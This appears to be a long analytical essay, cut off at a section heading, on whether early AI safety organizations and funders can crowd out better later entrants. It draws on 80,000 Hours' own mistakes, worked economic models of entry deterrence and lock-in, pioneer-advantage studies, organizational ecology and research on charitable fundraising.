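# Can Early AI Safety Organizations Crowd Out More Effective Later Entrants?

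## What would it mean for an early organization to crowd out a better one?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. The field began with a small number of researchers and donors and now includes companies, charities and government bodies. The first groups chose which problems to work on, hired from a small pool of interested people and shaped how later arrivals understood the subject. They may also have kept out groups that would have done the work better.

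The field has a political side and a technical side, which is alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment research into two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Researchers try training methods, test models for deception or dangerous skills, and build tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. A research agenda is the stated set of problems and methods that one group of researchers pursues.

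AI policy work deals with laws, standards and institutions, and includes drafting legislation, advising ministries and negotiating commitments with companies. Much of this is still at an early stage. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, while only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law.

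Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety researchers. Nonprofits do safety work outside the labs, governments run institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, and philanthropic funders pay for much of the nonprofits' work. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. These organizations depend on one another. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant and has Coefficient Giving as a funder, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The Alignment Project, a fund started in 2025, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Its backers, listed in *The Alignment Project* on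 the British government's grants site, include the UK and Canadian institutes, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. One company can therefore employ alignment researchers, help pay for outside ones and build the systems that both study.

An early organization, or first mover, is one of the first groups to work on a problem or use an approach. An incumbent is any organization, funder or research agenda that already holds a position in the field, whether or not it came first. An entrant is a new one trying to gain a position. An incumbent crowds out an entrant when its presence keeps the entrant from starting, delays its start or keeps it smaller. This does harm only if the entrant would have done more good, which depends on the counterfactual, or what would have happened if nobody had founded the incumbent.

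### How a useful project can set its field back

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours has thought about this problem at length, partly because it believes it contributed to it. The group belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* illustrates the problem with a first-year medical student who finds an injured pedestrian, says they know first aid and takes charge. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance holds off. The student does help, but the pedestrian may still end up worse off than if the student had walked past, because an experienced doctor would have taken over.

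The simplest way an early organization can crowd out a better one is by diverting people and money from it. A project that hires someone takes that person away from other work, and a donor who gives to one charity has less to give to the next. If the people and money would have gone somewhere better, the project does net harm even when everything it produces is good. 80,000 Hours thinks the danger grows when the founder is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates results, when donors and staff cannot tell which projects are best, and when the resources would have gone to good use anyway. The last condition matters a lot for AI safety, because hiring an engineer from another safety team takes resources from the field, unlike persuading one to leave an advertising company.

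Lock-in works more slowly. An early choice persists after people know of a better one, because changing has become difficult. 80,000 Hours gives an example from its own history. In its first years it promoted earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, to donate much of the salary. Its staff thought this was a good option but were not confident that it was the best, and they took the easy publicity. *Our mistakes*, a log of errors that the group kept up until early 2023, describes the result. Many attendees at a San Francisco conference in August 2014, supposedly the people who knew the group best, saw it primarily as an advocate of earning to give, although its staff believed that only a minority of people should take that path.

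Several statements to that effect did not change the impression. Most people give an organization little attention and keep their first impression of it. Journalists rely on earlier articles. A group that declares a belief attracts people who share it, and managers find it hard to abandon a strategy or dismiss colleagues. Correction can also overshoot. One post meant to cool enthusiasm for earning to give spread much further than its writers intended, which made 80,000 Hours' staff wary when the same problem arose with AI. In early 2020 they polled some highly engaged members of the movement, who thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times more highly than its staff did.

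This is good evidence that a small group's early message can outlast the group's belief in it. It is weaker evidence of damage. The log mentions people put off by the earning-to-give image but gives no count of them, and 80,000 Hours was able to change its advice even though its public image stuck.

80,000 Hours uses "crowding out" in a narrower sense: a group announces that it will work on a problem, and others stay away because they conclude that the problem is in hand. This can happen without any competition for money or staff. 80,000 Hours says that by announcing it would research how to do the most good with a career, it delayed anyone else in effective altruism from starting a similar project. The most wasteful cases are those in which the group does little after its announcement. Several people told 80,000 Hours that they would not start a local effective altruism chapter because one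 already existed, and the existing chapter then fell into neglect. The other two mechanisms can also keep entrants out, because a newcomer may never start if it cannot hire or if every donor is committed to an older approach.

80,000 Hours thinks these risks vary by field. It regards global health as fairly safe because the field is enormous, has an established reputation and can often measure its results. It suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure and much of the work consists of coordinating groups with conflicting interests. In a small field, one group's choices can change the direction of the whole field, and nearly everyone who might have founded a rival hears the group's announcement. Poor results would usually expose a weak incumbent, but if nobody can tell who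 is succeeding, people judge the work by who is doing it, which favours groups that are already known.

AI safety's legitimacy is probably less fragile than it was, now that governments run institutes and nominate advisers. Feedback is still poor, even on questions as concrete as how a model will behave. According to CADE, tests before release do not always predict what happens in use.

### What a charge of harm has to show

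Anyone can say of an early group that a better one might have existed. The charge of harmful crowding out needs more than that, and it fails if any of these conditions does:

- A better entrant was likely. Somebody had the ability, the interest and a realistic prospect of money, and would have acted within a few years.
- The incumbent caused the entrant's absence or delay. Founders also give up because they run out of savings, take other jobs or lose faith in the idea.
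- The loss exceeds what the incumbent did in the meantime. Years of modest work count for something when the alternative was years of none.
- The incumbent did not itself make the entrant possible, by training its founders, persuading its donors or showing that the problem was worth anyone's time.

The careers case is a fair test of these conditions because both sides wrote about it. In its review of 2019, 80,000 Hours noted that people sometimes expected it to cover all career advice in effective altruism, and that other groups might have filled the gaps sooner if it had said more prominently that it would not. It did not publish a list of what it would leave out until April 2020. At that point it expected to advise 200 to 300 people that year and could speak to only about a fifth of those who applied. It planned no new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare, and it offered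 little for people over 35 or in languages other than English.

Within months, *Introducing Probably Good* (Omer and Sella Nevo, 2020) announced a careers organization with a broader remit. The Nevos had felt the need for one "for a while" and approached 80,000 Hours after reading its list of gaps, which fits the idea that uncertainty about the incumbent's plans had been holding people back. But two years later, in *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space*, Hutchinson (2022) wrote that she still heard people rule out careers projects because "80k has it covered". Hutchinson, who ran the group's one-on-one advising, thought this was as odd as closing Harvard's physics department because MIT has one.

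So the incumbent probably did cause some delay, but the evidence that it crowded out a better organization is much weaker. Probably Good described itself as complementary to 80,000 Hours and planned to send some people there, so its service was different but not obviously better. Nobody has estimated how much harm the delay did. The incumbent also helped. Omer Nevo replied to Hutchinson that Probably Good's founders had feared treading on toes, but that the staff of 80,000 Hours had instead given them advice and support. 80,000 Hours says that it delayed others, but it names no project that would have started earlier. Its admission deserves some weight because it goes against its own interest, but it is still a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

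### A ten-year example

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how the conditions trade off. Suppose an early group produces 60 units of good a year for ten years. A better group, which would produce 100 a year, is ready to start after two years and will replace the early one unless something deters it. If nobody founds the early group, the field gets nothing for two years and then 100 units a year for eight years, for a total of 800. If the early group exists and deters the better one, the total is ten years at 60, or 600. If the early group exists and the better one replaces it anyway, the total is 120 plus 800, or 920.

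| | Successor ready after two years | Successor ready after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No early group | 800 | 500 |
| Early group deters the successor | 600 | 600 |
| Successor replaces the early group | 920 | 800 |

Let p be the chance that the early group deters the better one. If the better group would be ready after two years, founding the early group yields an average of 600p + 920(1 − p), or 920 − 320p. This is more than 800 when p is below 37.5 percent, so founding early helps below that threshold and does harm above it.

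The threshold moves a great deal with the date. If the better group would have come only after five years, the early group does more good even when deterrence is certain, by 600 to 500. The break-even point for certain deterrence is an arrival after four years. In general, with an early group that produces a per year, a successor that produces b, a horizon of T years and an arrival after t years, founding helps when

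p < at / ((b − a)(T − t)).

The numerator is what the early group adds before a better one is ready. The denominator is what the field loses afterwards if the better group stays away. If an announced project produces nothing, a is zero, so any chance of deterring the better group makes the project harmful.

Delaying a better group does less harm than deterring it. In the two-year case, each year of delay loses 40 units, so founding the early group is still better than waiting unless it delays the successor by more than three years. If the early group is certain to deter a better one, but the better one might not have appeared anyway, founding gives 600 units and waiting gives 800 multiplied by the chance that the better group would have appeared. Waiting is therefore better only if that chance is above 75 percent. An early group may also make a successor more likely, for instance by training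 its founders, and the table leaves out this benefit.

The table also leaves out what the early group's staff and money would have produced elsewhere. Suppose that is 20 units a year, and the successor's 100 is already net of what its own resources would have produced elsewhere. The early group's net contribution is then 40 a year, and the tolerable chance of deterrence falls from 37.5 percent to about 17 percent.

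In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that if you take up a project that someone more competent would otherwise have taken up, you can do as much harm as you would have done good by succeeding. This is the worst case, in which the early group achieves nothing and the displaced group would have reached the goal. In the example, where the early group does middling work, deterrence leaves the field 200 units below where it would have been without that group, a loss equal to a third of what the group itself produces. In both cases the damage scales with the importance of the problem, so crowding out matters more in AI safety than in less important fields.

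### Why "more effective" is hard to judge

The example assumes that somebody knows the figures 60 and 100, but even an organization that works hard at measuring itself can be badly wrong. 80,000 Hours used to score the career changes it had brought about. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, followed up with some of the people behind the best results in its 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several gave it significantly less credit than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organization's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

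An error of that size can reverse the conclusion. If the early group in the example really produces 30 units a year instead of 60, the tolerable chance of deterrence drops to about 11 percent. If the successor would really produce 50 instead of 100, it was never the better group, so the early group can't be blamed for crowding out a better one.

Success is harder to measure in AI safety than in career advice, because the main aim is to prevent disasters, and nobody can count the disasters that were prevented. Papers, staff and statutes can be counted, but all of them can increase while the danger stays the same. International development charities at least have a common benchmark in GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households and could use much more money. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Its researchers also disagree about which dangers are real and which methods could work, so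 two well-informed people may rank the same pair of organizations in opposite orders. People who complain that an incumbent has crowded out something better are often already convinced that their own approach is better.

Credit is also hard to divide. Suppose a safety technique needs both an early group's theory and a later group's engineers. The technique would not exist if either group were missing, so each can claim all of it as its counterfactual effect, and adding the claims together counts it twice. This problem comes up constantly when comparing an early organization with its successors, because the successors usually built on earlier work.

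Evidence is also missing, because an organization that nobody founded has no accounts, staff list or publications. Researchers can study only the newcomers that got through, and can infer little from their number about how many others gave up. A field may have few entrants because an incumbent deterred them, or because few people wanted to start anything.

The remaining evidence is indirect. People sometimes report that they held back because of an incumbent, as they did to Hutchinson, but an incumbent's presence is also a comfortable explanation for a project that would have failed anyway. The timing of entry is more informative, particularly when an incumbent withdraws. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the group would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and do little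 or no further research on careers in unrelated areas. It invited others to start, for example, a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. If many new groups then started in those areas, that would suggest 80,000 Hours had been crowding them out. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, because founders and donors also learned from the announcement that a leading group in their movement now thought most of the best opportunities were elsewhere.

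## When can a first mover keep out a better rival?

The ten-year example used an invented number for the chance that an early group deters a better one. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what makes such a chance high or low, mostly for companies that want to keep rivals out. Few AI safety groups would say they want that, but some of the mechanisms work even when nobody intends them to.

### Commitments that make entry unprofitable

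Suppose one company has a market to itself and earns 100. If a rival enters, the incumbent can share the market, in which case each earns 40, or start a price war, in which case the incumbent earns 10 and the rival loses 20. The incumbent can threaten a price war to deter the rival, but once the rival has entered, the incumbent earns more by sharing. The rival can work this out in advance, so it enters despite the threat.

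Now suppose the incumbent first spends 35 on a large plant that it cannot resell and that earns back its cost only at high output. It now ends up with 5 if it shares the market, but still gets 10 if it fights. Fighting is now the better response to entry, so the rival stays out and the incumbent keeps 65, more than the 40 it would have earned by sharing without the plant.

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms deter entry when they have enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, partly because capacity is irreversible. He thought firms might leave some of it idle until a rival appeared, which would raise costs without benefiting customers. Spence assumed that the incumbent would use all its capacity after entry, even if it would earn more by holding back. AUEB's lecture notes, *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, attribute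 his idle capacity to this threat, which a rational incumbent would not carry out. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a working paper that became a well-known article the next year, analysed how an incumbent's early decisions change what the entrant expects to happen after it enters. On his account, capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would want to use it.

A much better rival will enter despite the plant if its product would earn 5 even in a price war. A commitment of this size keeps out rivals that are somewhat better than the incumbent, but blocking a rival with a larger advantage takes a larger commitment.

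### Filling every niche

An incumbent can also leave no room in the market for a newcomer. Schmalensee (1978), in *Entry Deterrence in the Ready-to-Eat Breakfast Cereal Industry*, studied American cereal makers while the leading producers faced an antitrust case. They launched new brands rather than compete on price, and Schmalensee argued that this tended to deter entry and protect their profits.

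Suppose 100 buyers have tastes spread evenly around a circle, with four brands spaced equally around it. Each buyer chooses the nearest brand, so each brand has 25 customers. A brand needs 15 to cover its costs, so all four make a profit. A fifth brand placed halfway between two others would win only the buyers closer to it than to either neighbour, which is 12 or 13 people. It would lose money, so nobody launches it.

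This result depends on the old brands staying where they are. If all five brands could be spaced evenly again, each would have 20 customers and the newcomer would survive. Schmalensee assumed that brands are relatively immobile, since a company can't easily turn a sugary children's cereal into a health food. Incumbents also can't fill niches they haven't noticed, and Schmalensee discussed firms that entered a new segment of the market in the 1970s.

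A research organization could do something similar by spreading its staff thinly across every open problem in its field. Each project might be too small to achieve much but still take enough of the available interest to make a group dedicated to that problem look redundant.

### What arriving first is worth

Capacity and brands are two of many advantages that an early company may have. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) discusses others, including a technological lead and early control of scarce assets, such as good sites or the few capable suppliers. Customers may also stay because of switching costs, which are whatever they would lose by moving to another company.

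Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) listed four advantages of entering late. Late entrants can use what the pioneer paid to discover, they can wait until it is clear what works and what people want, a major change in technology can give them a new way to enter, and the incumbent may be too rigid to respond. Their 1998 review, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, added that uncertainty often keeps pioneers from seeing the best opportunities, so early entrants may build up resources that turn out to be worth little as the market develops.

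In a field such as AI safety, an early group that hired mathematicians for a problem that later calls for engineers will be easy to overtake. But its staff, and the donors who believed in its approach, may be slow to admit that the problem has changed.

### Why everyone may pick the worse option

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur explained how a whole field could settle on an inferior approach even when every member chooses sensibly. He considered technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because users find faults, engineers fix them, and suppliers learn to make the parts.

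Research agendas plausibly behave in the same way. A newcomer to a popular agenda finds colleagues, software, reviewers who understand the work and jobs to apply for. Suppose that researchers arrive one at a time and choose between agendas A and B. If n people already work on an agenda, the next to join gets

10 + n from A, or 4 + 3n from B.

The starting payoffs, 10 for A and 4 for B, come from a table in Arthur's article. The first researcher picks A because it pays more. The second compares 11 with 4, because one person now works on A and nobody works on B, and the third compares 12 with 4. Everyone picks A, and each choice makes B less attractive relative to A for the next researcher.

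Yet B would serve a large group better. Its payoff grows three times as fast as A's, and from the fifth member onwards, each joiner gets more from B than they would from joining A in the same position. The two agendas' total payoffs are equal at seven people. With 30 people, A yields 735 units in total, while B would have yielded 1,425. Nobody has made a mistake, since the early members would have had to accept lower payoffs for the benefit of later ones.

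A sponsor can break the pattern by paying people to join B until B can attract members unaided. If A has three members, it offers the next joiner 13. B offers its first three joiners 4, 7 and 10, so the sponsor must pay them 9, 6 and 3, a total of 18. The fourth person gets 13 from either, and after that B offers more. If A has 30 members, it offers 40, and the sponsor must pay twelve people a total of 234. These totals assume that A's size stays fixed, and the sponsor must pay more if people keep joining A in the meantime.

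| People already in A | People the sponsor must pay | Total payment | Future joiners needed before B is worth starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | more than 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | more than 10 |
| 12 | 6 | 63 | more than 19 |
| 30 | 12 | 234 | more than 37 |

The cost grows roughly with the square of A's lead, so intervening early is much cheaper. Arthur made a similar point about governments, whose small taxes or subsidies may do nothing once the gap is wide. The last column compares the total that future joiners would produce if they all went to B with the total if they all went to A. It leaves out the sponsor's payments, which only move money between people. With 30 people in A and only 20 more expected, the field does better by staying with A, even though starting with B would have been better still.

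A is certain to win in this example, but Arthur was mainly interested in cases where chance decides. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), the working paper behind the article, two kinds of people arrive in random order, one preferring A and the other B. Suppose each person values their favourite 6 units more than the alternative, and each existing member of a side adds 1 unit to its value. Once A is seven people ahead, even those who prefer B will choose A. The lead changes at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, until one side is seven ahead, and from then on everybody joins that side. An observer who knows everyone's tastes still can't predict which side will win.

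Arthur made some strong assumptions to reach this result. People must choose a technology as soon as their turn comes. Their payoff is fixed when they adopt it, whatever others do afterwards. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can charge for it or promote it.

### How often does this happen?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, challenged the last of these assumptions. If B had an owner who expected 30 people to arrive, and nobody had joined A yet, the owner could pay the first two people a total of 9 and let the third join free. Each later member would pay up to the difference between what B gave them and the 10 on offer from A, for a total of up to 1,134. A's owner could respond with discounts but would run out of money sooner, because A creates less value for a group of that size. Their own example is landowners in two rival towns, who can subsidise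 the first firms to settle and recover the cost in rent from later ones.

They also thought people would look ahead. If members' payoffs keep rising as others join, and everyone knows the group will be large, all could choose B from the start, though this isn't guaranteed. With 31 people in the field, each gets 40 if all are in A and 94 if all are in B, but anyone who moves from A to B alone gets 4. People will move only if they expect the others to move too. Arthur found that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

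Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations that people call lock-in. In the first, an early choice sticks and is as good as any other. In the second, it proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people could have known better and had a feasible way to do better. Liebowitz and Margolis counted only the third as a market failure, and they found no convincing documented case of it.

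The first mover in home video recorders quickly lost to a rival that customers preferred. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 with a larger cassette and longer recording times. It was outselling Betamax within months, and by two to one in mid-1979. In the popular story, Betamax was the better format and VHS won through luck, but reviews in *Consumer Reports* rated the VHS picture better twice, the Betamax picture better once and the two equal once.

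Cowan (1990) offered a stronger candidate for lock-in to an inferior technology. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which Cowan treated as inferior to other designs. The US Navy had adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines, so it had a long lead when a civilian market appeared and was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. The Navy, which had its own requirements, made the early choice that electricity companies later had to live with.

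Failures are rare in Liebowitz and Margolis's account partly because they define failure narrowly. They do not count an outcome as a failure if changing course would do more harm than good. But someone asking whether a field would have done better without an early group has to count such an outcome as a loss, even if nobody was to blame. Their stronger argument is that a technology's merit depends on how much people have worked on it. Nobody knows how good electric cars would be after a century of the investment that petrol engines received. For the same reason, it is hard to show that a neglected research agenda was the better one.

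In a later model of Cowan's, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. The option that people tried first therefore looks better and safer, and they may never try the other one often enough to learn that it is superior.

### The pioneers that vanished from the record

Theory can show that a first mover might keep out a better rival, but not how often first movers keep their position at all. For years the data seemed to favour them. Studies based on a large business database put the average market share of pioneers at 29 percent. But the database covered only surviving businesses, and it relied on a single informant in each one to report whether the business had been a pioneer. More than half of the informants said their business had been one.

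Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, went back to sources written while each market was forming. They used 450 articles and 125 books to find the first firm to sell in each product category, including firms that had since disappeared. These older sources can change which firm counts as the pioneer. In the 1960s, for example, the business press described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before Miller Lite, which many people think was the first light beer.

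Golder and Tellis studied 50 categories and could calculate results for 36. They counted a pioneer as failed if it no longer sold in the category under the original brand name, and 47 percent had failed. Pioneers' average market share was 10 percent counting failures as zero, and 19 percent among survivors. Only 11 percent of pioneers still led their markets. Golder and Tellis chose two of the sample's three parts from categories with long-lived leaders or famous pioneers, so the selection did not disfavor pioneers.

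The companies that lasted were the ones Golder and Tellis called early leaders, which had the largest market share when a market began to grow quickly. Only 8 percent of them had failed, and 53 percent still led. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer, though the gap was five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis credited their success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

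| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Being first gave companies weak protection, but those that were biggest when the market began to grow quickly tended to keep their position. Someone worried about lock-in in AI safety should therefore look most closely at the groups that were large when money and people began to arrive in quantity, whether or not they were first.

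The study measured market share rather than profit, and it did not separate the effect of timing from the effects of good management or advertising. It covered only products that eventually found a market. It also could not count rivals that never launched, so the 13-year gap does not prove that pioneers held others back.

A later paper, *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, used data on 36 product categories, with measures of what consumers valued for 12 of them. Pioneers did better where buyers cared more about variety and worse where they cared more about quality. They also had lower market shares and failed more often where later technology was much better than the original. This suggests that better rivals can win, provided that buyers can recognize quality.

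### When early groups make room for later ones

Economists usually study one incumbent and one entrant, while sociologists who work on organizational ecology study whole populations of organizations and ask what makes the number of new ones rise or fall. One of their main ideas, density dependence, is that the number of new organizations depends on how many of the same kind already exist. When there are few, each new one makes that kind of organization more familiar and respectable, so the next founder finds it easier to recruit and raise money. Once there are many, they compete for the same members and funds, and fewer people start another.

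A simple model of this makes the founding rate proportional to exp(aN − bN²), where N is the number of existing organizations, a measures the gain in legitimacy and b measures the growing competition. The rate rises until N reaches a/(2b) and then falls. An early group can therefore encourage new entrants while the field is small and help discourage them once it is crowded.

Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the idea on US national labour unions from 1836 to 1985. The best-fitting models had a curved relationship of this kind between the number of unions and the rate at which people founded new ones. Hannan and Freeman also suggested that early groups help by training the founders of later ones, since often only insiders know how to run such an organization.

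Hannan and Freeman also found that an older form of union did not keep out a newer one. The number of craft unions, which organized workers by trade, had no effect on the founding of industrial unions, which organized everyone in an industry. Growth in industrial unions, however, reduced the founding of craft unions. These results don't show whether the change was good for workers, because Hannan and Freeman counted unions and did not judge which were better. They also warned against treating small size as failure. A union of skilled banknote printers, founded in 1899, was still active in 1985. It had never had more than 300 members because it had already organized everyone in its trade.

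In 1985, the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed another way for large and small organizations to coexist, which he called resource partitioning. Large generalists compete for the middle of a market, where most customers are and where size is an advantage. This leaves people with unusual tastes poorly served, and specialists can survive by catering to them.

American brewing is the best-known example. AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?* summarizes a study by Carroll and Anand Swaminathan of why small breweries and brewpubs multiplied during the same two decades in which a few very large brewers took over most of the market. Carroll and Kovács (2010), in *Niche width and scale in organizational competition*, used a computer model to work out when this should happen. In the model, large organizations dominate where size brings strong advantages, and narrow ones multiply where an organization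 that serves many needs serves each of them worse. Where both are true, the market splits between a few large organizations and many specialists.

A field that looks open by this measure may still be closed to some entrants. For example, a large brewer leaves room for a maker of sour beer but not for a slightly better large brewer. Similarly, the presence of many small groups in niches of AI safety would be weak evidence that a better general-purpose organization could also have started.

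### What changes when the payer is not the user

The evidence that better products overtake pioneers comes from markets in which buyers use what they buy, so it probably overstates how quickly a better nonprofit would overtake a worse one. Someone who buys a video recorder finds out how long it records and can buy a different kind next time. In most charities one person pays and another receives the service, so the payer may never learn that it was poor. AI safety is an extreme case, because donors pay for research meant to benefit everyone, and neither they nor the beneficiaries can easily tell whether it worked. Golder and Tellis's failure rate is also a doubtful guide to nonprofits, because a company closes when it loses its customers, but a charity can survive for as long as its donors believe in it.

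Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for lock-in also works poorly for research agendas, because it needs an owner who pays the first people to switch and recovers the money from those who follow. Nobody owns a research agenda, so a sponsor who pays 18 or 234 units to establish B will collect nothing from the researchers who join later. A philanthropic funder might pay anyway because it wants the result. But it would have to notice that B is better, which is the main difficulty when quality is hard to see, and be willing to back a group that the field's most respected people have passed over.

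Charities rarely threaten anyone, but a founder who wants a problem solved is easier to deter than a company, because they should be glad that somebody else is working on it. They also have less reason than a profit-seeking rival to doubt that the incumbent would really use its spare capacity. Spence's assumption that the incumbent will use all its capacity was a flaw in a model of companies, but it may be a fairly accurate description of what altruistic founders believe about each other. 80,000 Hours' account of how its own announcement delayed others fits this description.

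Some conditions favour newcomers more in nonprofit research than in business. Nonprofit researchers usually publish their results and hold few patents, so a late entrant can freely use what the pioneer learned. Increasing returns don't depend on a profit motive, so Arthur's mechanism applies to research too. But as in business, early members of a field may also make it easier for everyone who follows.

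Findings from organizational ecology need the least adapting to AI safety, since the field already studies organizations that do not seek profit. Archibald (2008) examined American self-help and mutual-aid groups from 1955 to 2000 and found that political and social acceptance at first helped new groups form but later reduced foundings, because the established groups' identity had become fixed in a way that hindered newcomers. The match with AI safety is still imperfect, because people who join a union or a self-help group use it themselves and can leave if it does them no good.

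## Do charities take money from one another?

The people most likely to support a new charity may already give to an older one. If they set aside a fixed sum for a cause, each dollar they give the older charity is one less for the new one. But both charities can grow if a good appeal persuades people to give more in total. Economists have tested these possibilities mainly on charities that feed, house or rescue people.

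In that literature, "crowding out" usually means that private gifts to a charity fall after it wins a government grant. This effect involves one charity and two sources of money, so studies of it can't show whether one charity takes money from another. They do show how a charity behaves once someone else covers its costs, which matters to newcomers in the same field.

### What charities do after winning a grant

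The traditional explanation is that taxpayers regard a government grant to a charity as money they have already given, so they cut their own gifts. This assumes that donors know about the grant. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, considered another possibility, that the charity itself stops asking for donations. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American social-service charities from 1985 to 2002. On average, these charities received $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

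A disaster that leaves many people homeless brings in more grants and more gifts, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked for changes in grants that were unrelated to a charity's appeal to donors. They used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which can affect how much federal money local charities receive. To isolate the effect of fundraising, they used each charity's debts and the cost of its premises, since financial pressure makes managers raise more money.

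The study found that a $1,000 grant reduced private gifts by about $757. The charity cut its fundraising spending by $141, which cost it almost $800 in donations because each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in more than five. Donors' own response to the grant added back about $41. Including the $141 it saved, the charity still ended up $384 better off.

The margin of error for this effect runs from about $180 to more than $1,300 for each $1,000. But when Andreoni and Payne left out one type of charity at a time, reduced fundraising still explained at least 80 percent of the fall. Meer and Tajali (2021) found something similar on DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public for classroom funding. Higher school budgets reduced donations a little, entirely because teachers posted fewer requests.

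*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) reports that most charities set a fundraising target for the year and more or less stop when they reach it. This would explain why a charity gives up five dollars in donations to save one dollar on fundraising, rather than raising as much as it can. Rating agencies may reinforce the habit, because they mark down charities that spend heavily on fundraising.

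An incumbent that has met its fundraising target can help newcomers or hurt them. Its donors are freer to consider other groups' appeals, but it also stops recruiting new donors, which early groups are often best placed to do in a young field. An AI safety group that won a large grant in the field's first years had less reason to seek out wealthy people who had never heard of the problem, some of whom might later have funded newer groups.

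### Why free entry can waste money

In *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, Rose-Ackerman (1982) modeled how charities would compete for donations if anyone could start one. In the model, people learn of a charity only if it sends them a brochure. Each charity writes to its most likely donors first and stops when another brochure would raise no more than it costs. New charities keep entering as long as they can cover their mailing costs. Some of what a new charity raises would have gone to other charities, but its manager ignores their loss.

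Suppose donors give a total of $1 million a year, no matter how many charities write to them, and each charity must spend $100,000 on mailings to get an equal share.

| Charities | Raised by each | Left for each one's work | Left for work across the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 5 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 9 | $111,000 | $11,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

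If there are five charities, a sixth would raise about $167,000 and have $67,000 left for its work, so its founders have good reason to start. But the other five together lose $167,000, and the total left for work across the field falls from $500,000 to $400,000. The field gains only if the newcomer does more than two and a half times as much good per dollar as the others.

The newcomer may also attract money that people would otherwise have spent on themselves. If that comes to more than $100,000, the field has more to spend on its work than before, even if the newcomer is no better than the rest. The result therefore depends largely on how much new appeals increase total donations.

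Rose-Ackerman did not think real charities were close to spending everything on brochures, because few people want to found a charity and donors are often loyal to the ones they know. These barriers preserve money for services but reduce the variety of charities, and she saw no reason to think they strike the right balance. Andreoni and Payne's results also count against the model's assumption that charities keep mailing until the last dollar spent brings in only a dollar, since the charities they studied were getting back more than five.

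A more recent model, in *Competing for Donations* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2023), still points to waste. It used data on American nonprofits to estimate how charities advertise to individual donors. Competition led them to spend too much on advertising, and the waste grew as more money became available. A field with growing funding may therefore put more of its effort into competing for donors.

80,000 Hours' *Why most charity fundraisers cause harm* took the argument further. It assumed that people have a fairly stable budget for charity, so fundraising mostly moves money around, and that a few charities do far more good per pound than the rest, so average effectiveness is well above that of the typical charity. Suppose a typical charity spends £1 to raise £4, and 80p of this would otherwise have gone to a charity five times as effective. The typical charity's £3 profit produces 3 units of good.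 The better charity would have spent 20p to raise the 80p, and the remaining 60p would also have produced 3 units. The fundraising therefore does no net good, even though four-fifths of the money would not otherwise have gone to charity.

By the same reasoning, a newcomer that is much better than the incumbents does good by taking their donors, and an incumbent does harm by keeping them. However, by an estimate in the post's notes, an extra £1 of fundraising increases total giving by about £1.90, so nearly half of the £4 is new money, which weakens the post's main premise.

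### What happens when one cause gets a burst of donations

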